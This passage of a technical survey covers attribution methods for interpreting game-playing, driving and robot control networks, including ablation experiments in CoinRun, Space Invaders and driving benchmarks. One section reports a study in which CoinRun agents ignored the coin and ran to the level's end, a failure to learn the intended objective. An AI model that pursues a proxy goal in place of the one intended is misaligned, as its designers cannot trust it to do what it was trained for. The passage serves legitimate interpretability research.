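Most of the groups consisted almost entirely of one channel. With four groups, one corresponded to buzzsaws, one to coins, one to enemies moving left, and one to the agent or enemies moving right. Grouping activations instead produced leading groups that responded to walls, the end of a platform and the edge of the screen, which are common in the pictures but matter less to success.

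In one picture, ten combinations of position and group accounted for more than 80% of the total absolute attribution. The team suggested that the network recognises objects by a few distinctive pixels, because the game contains only a handful of different drawings.

### Failures and false alarms

The agent finished more than 99% of levels, and the team went through some of its failures frame by frame. In one, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in the air. The agent could no longer see the saw and had no memory of it, so it drifted too far right and hit the saw. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump, which made it step off a box and onto an enemy. The team chose these cases because they were clear, so they don't indicate how often the method can explain a failure.

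To find errors in the value estimate, the team searched for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the network had predicted. At one such moment, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step. Using the contributions, the team traced the jump to the coin channel, which had responded to a curved yellow-brown shape next to a wall in the background. At another moment, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% because the buzzsaw channel responded to the agent, which was crouching in front of a mottled background. Neither error lasted long enough to change what the agent did.

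### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

The team then tested the groups by editing the network. If v is a group's list of weights and a is the list of channel activations at one position, they changed the next layer's weights so that it received

a − v (v · a) / ‖v‖²

This removes the part of a that points in the direction of v. With v = (0, 1, 0) and a = (3, 5, 2), the next layer receives (3, 0, 2). Since most groups were close to single channels, the edit nearly amounts to disconnecting one channel. The table shows how often each version failed because of each obstacle, over 10,000 levels:

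| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Failures at buzzsaws rose more than thirtyfold, while other kinds of failure did not increase. The edit aimed at enemies moving left also affected enemies moving right, though this matters less because enemies can turn round. The team did not report removing arbitrary channels for comparison. Still, the two edits serve as controls for each other, and damage this specific would be hard to explain if the groups were meaningless.

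The last row limits the claim, because the edit raised the failure rate by only 12.4 percentage points, 39% of the 31.8-point increase from making buzzsaws invisible. Repeating the edit raised its effect to about half of that increase before other abilities suffered. The network therefore has other ways to detect buzzsaws, which the value attribution missed.

The team found the groups by explaining the value estimate, but disconnecting a channel also changes the action scores, and only the actions can steer the agent into a saw. The result confirms that the same channel serves both outputs, but not the size of any contribution to the value.

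### Signs that nobody could explain

Coins mostly had positive contributions and enemies negative ones, as expected. But in one picture, the buzzsaw channel had a positive contribution at one position and a negative one next to it. The team's best guess was that the network uses features that tend to occur together. Suppose the value should rise by 2 points when the end of the level comes into view, where there is always a coin and a long wall. The network could learn to add 1 for each, or to add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both would give equally good forecasts and complete sets of contributions. The −1 would correctly describe that network, but it wouldn't mean that walls are a bad sign.

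Unusual pictures were even harder to explain. When the buzzsaw channel responded to the crouching agent, most groups had both large positive and large negative contributions, and a substantial part of the total came from outside the groups. The team had no good explanation for this. This is a serious weakness because people most want explanations for unusual moments.

The scores were also harder to interpret for agents trained on fewer levels. The team varied the number of training levels, trained two agents for each number, and two researchers judged how many of each agent's eight groups made sense. On average they accepted 20% of the groups for agents trained on 100 levels and 84% for agents trained on 100,000. The agents trained on 100 levels finished only 62% to 64% of new levels, and their value estimates depended on irrelevant objects in the background. An agent that has memorised its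 levels does rely on the background, so an explanation that looks strange can still be accurate. The exact percentages mean little, because the judges could sometimes guess which kind of agent they were judging and the team stopped once the trend seemed clear.

### The agent that ignored the coin

In the CoinRun study, the coin contributed positively to the value estimate, but this does not establish that the agent was pursuing the coin. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on ordinary levels and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Putting the coin in a random place in a few per cent of the training levels made this failure less common.

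A blog post about the same experiments, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* by jbkjr and Langosco (2021), applied the attribution tools to the moved coins. The network from the original study also ignored them. On the new levels, the coin generally no longer contributed positively to the value. A new grouping of the channels produced several groups that mixed coins with buzzsaws or coloured ground, but no clear coin group. In one complete game, the value estimate rose much more when the end wall came into view than when the coin did.

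A commenter on the post agreed that the agent is best described as heading for the end of the level, but questioned what the attributions proved:

- The original network had learned from pictures with the speed painted into a corner. The new levels came from a version of the game without it, so more than the position of the coin had changed.
- jbkjr and Langosco used the new levels both to find the groups and to compute the contributions. The old coin channel might still have contributed, but too weakly to get a group of its own.
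- A group's example pictures are its most extreme cases, so a group that gives coins only a little weight can still have coins in most of its examples.
- A contribution can shrink because the channel responds less to the coin, or because the later layers make less use of the response.

The last point is easy to check because a contribution in layer integrated gradients is a change in activation times an average gradient. For example, a channel's contribution might fall from 6 (3 × 2) to 1. If the new product is 0.5 × 2, the activation change shrank, which places the difference in the earlier layers. If it is 3 × 1/3, the gradient shrank, which places the difference in the later layers. Recomputing the scores with the old groups would address the second objection.

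In a later version of their paper, Koch and colleagues approached the question without unit attribution. They compared the average value estimate on 950 pictures from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Gradients with respect to the pixels highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

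Koch and colleagues then built levels in which the agent could walk through the end wall. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin usually is in training. An agent acting on that estimate would have stayed there, but this one continued right all 114 times it reached the wall. They conclude that the value output favours the wall, the policy favours moving right, and neither has learned to favour the coin.

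The original contributions can still be correct despite this. They divided the value estimate on pictures in which the coin and the end of the level appeared together, and Koch and colleagues measured values in networks they had trained themselves. But a contribution to the value estimate doesn't show what the agent pursues. Investigating that requires an action contrast, such as "jump towards the coin rather than run on", and a reference picture that is identical except that the coin is missing.

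### A lesion study in Space Invaders

Researchers removed units from control networks and let the agent keep playing before they began using gradients. The multi-perturbation method of Keinan and colleagues, introduced in the first section, originally required the network's performance, or an approximation of it, for every combination of removed neurons. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* added versions for larger networks and applied them to evolved food-searching agents with up to 100 neural elements. *Neural processing of counting* used the method to compare two kinds of artificial neuron in evolved agents that had to count. One kind, the integrate-and-fire neuron, adds up its input over time.

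Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, chose a network small enough to study exhaustively. It has 19 neurons and 51 connections, wired by an evolutionary algorithm, and six of the neurons represent the possible actions. The network plays Space Invaders, in which the player shoots at descending aliens and dodges their fire. Another network compresses each picture of the game into six numbers, and the player network receives the numbers for two successive pictures so that its input shows which way the shots are moving.

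The network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person. It plays poorly but does use its input, since its average fell to 175 when it received noise instead. Fakhar and Hilgetag removed a neuron by cutting all its connections, so the reference is a signal of zero.

Removing either of two input neurons did more damage than removing any other single neuron, and removing neuron 0 made almost no difference. Among single connections, cutting the one from neuron 0 to itself did the most damage, even though removing neuron 0 also removes that connection.

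The wiring explains the paradox. Neuron 0 stands for the action "do nothing". An input neuron, number −4, excites it, and the connection to itself has a negative weight and holds it down. The table shows what happens when either connection or both are missing, with 1 for normal play and 0 for an agent that mostly stands still. The numbers simplify the real scores:

| Connection from −4 | Connection from 0 to itself | Play |
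|---|---|---|
| present | present | 1 |
| present | cut | 0 |
| cut | present | 1 |
| cut | cut | 1 |

Cutting only neuron 0's inhibitory self-connection makes the neuron too active, so the agent chooses "do nothing" too often and the aliens shoot it. If the excitation is also removed, the self-connection has nothing to suppress.

The Shapley values for this table are 1/2 for the self-connection and −1/2 for the connection from −4. Suppose we start with both connections cut and switch them on one at a time. If the connection from −4 comes first, it lowers the score by 1 point, and the self-connection then restores it. If the self-connection comes first, neither changes the score. In the real network, sampling 1,000 orders gave the same pattern, with a large positive value for the self-connection and a large negative one for the connection from −4. Removing the connection from −4 alone had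 not revealed its effect.

Shapley analysis also ranked neuron 0 first among the neurons. Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute this to its self-connection, but the table doesn't fully explain the ranking. Removing only neuron 0 cuts both connections and leaves play intact, so its high value must come from games in which other neurons were missing too. Those games may not show much about how the intact network plays.

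Each value is read as a share of the 337 points, so a value of 80 would be about 24% of the performance. Strictly, the values add up to the difference between the intact network's score and its score with everything cut. The latter may not be zero, because an agent that ignores the screen can still hit aliens by luck.

Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how much each single removal changed the correlations between the neurons' activities. Removals that changed these correlations more also lowered the score more, but the changes in correlation were not associated with the Shapley values. The agreement between the changes in correlation and the losses in score does not independently confirm the single-removal ranking, because both measures came from removing one element at a time and missed the same interactions.

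Using the return as the target takes a lot of computation. For a network of 19 neurons, the Shapley analysis used about 70,000 combinations of cuts with 16 games for each, or more than a million games in total. The sampling methods that Dixit and colleagues, including Fakhar and Hilgetag, later used on a language model would also work on a larger game-playing network, but each sample would still require several complete games.

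### Driving networks

An end-to-end driving network turns camera images into a planned path with a single model, without separate programs for recognising objects and planning. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) studied two such networks in *Driving the Wrong Way*. Most of their results concern GTRS, which scores every path in a fixed set and picks the best. GTRS has separate outputs for progress, collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights and other requirements, so each can serve as a target for attribution.

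The units are the 256 features of a sparse autoencoder inserted just before the scoring outputs. At most 64 are active at once. The features were scored in two ways, only one of which uses a reference.

For single scenes, relevance propagation started from the chosen path's score. In one scene, the chosen path went straight ahead. A feature for yellow road markings at left turns was strongly active but had negative relevance, because the option of turning left counted against the straight path. The most active features differed considerably from the most relevant ones.

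To connect features with outputs over many scenes, they compared each feature with its mean over the dataset. They first estimated the effects with attribution patching. For the most promising features, they then replaced the activation with the mean and measured how much each output changed. This part is reference-based, but because they averaged the absolute changes, the scores no longer sum to a meaningful total.

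Features that responded to a car ahead influenced every output, including the one for traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that the network has learned a correlation, since a car close in front often means a junction. When they repeated the analysis for paths that would probably hit the car ahead, the same features had a much stronger effect on the collision outputs. The candidate path is therefore part of the attribution target. Analyzing only the chosen paths, which avoid collisions anyway, would have underestimated the effect of these features.

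Outputs that measure compliance create another difficulty. The traffic-light output is highest when there is no violation, including when there is no traffic light. It is close to its maximum both in most scenes and in those used for the mean, which leaves little difference to explain. Motzkus and Bernhard recommend looking at the scenes with the lowest scores and suggest that future networks predict violations instead.

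They then set three features to zero. One had a negative influence on several outputs, and the other two were closely correlated with it. The table gives the results on a driving benchmark, measured by the benchmark's own rules and not by the network's forecasts:

| Measure | With autoencoder | Three features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the road | 0.746 | 0.875 |
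| No collisions at fault | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

Inserting the autoencoder lowered the overall score from 0.524, so the edit's gain is 0.096 over the network with the autoencoder but 0.069 over the original network. Even the smaller gain is large, and the edit required no retraining. The edited network selects more cautious paths, which explains the loss of progress. There is no comparison with removing three other features, so many edits that make the car more cautious might also raise the score.

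### Robot policies

A robot's motors take a number, such as a torque, rather than a choice from a list. Policies for such tasks often output the mean of a normal distribution and sample the command from that distribution. Beechey and colleagues propose using this mean as the target for behaviour. The contributions are then in units of torque, and a robot arm with seven joints has seven targets. The signs no longer indicate good or bad outcomes, and averages over scenes should again use absolute values. Otherwise, the contributions of a unit that steers left in left-hand bends and right in right-hand bends could average to zero.

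Reference-based scoring of hidden units is still rare in driving and robotics. According to Motzkus and Bernhard, earlier explanations of driving networks mostly show where the network's attention goes or which parts of the image matter, sometimes using integrated gradients. They knew of no other work that breaks down the internal layers of an end-to-end driving network into interpretable concepts. They add that such analyses are largely missing for vision-language-action models, which turn images and written instructions into actions.

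SVERL's reference requires knowing how often the agent visits each state, which is hard to estimate when positions and speeds vary continuously. For this reason, Beechey and colleagues give no worked example for continuous actions. A paired reference avoids the problem. To find which units made a robot arm swerve around an obstacle, one can run the network on the same scene with the obstacle erased and divide the difference in torque among the units.
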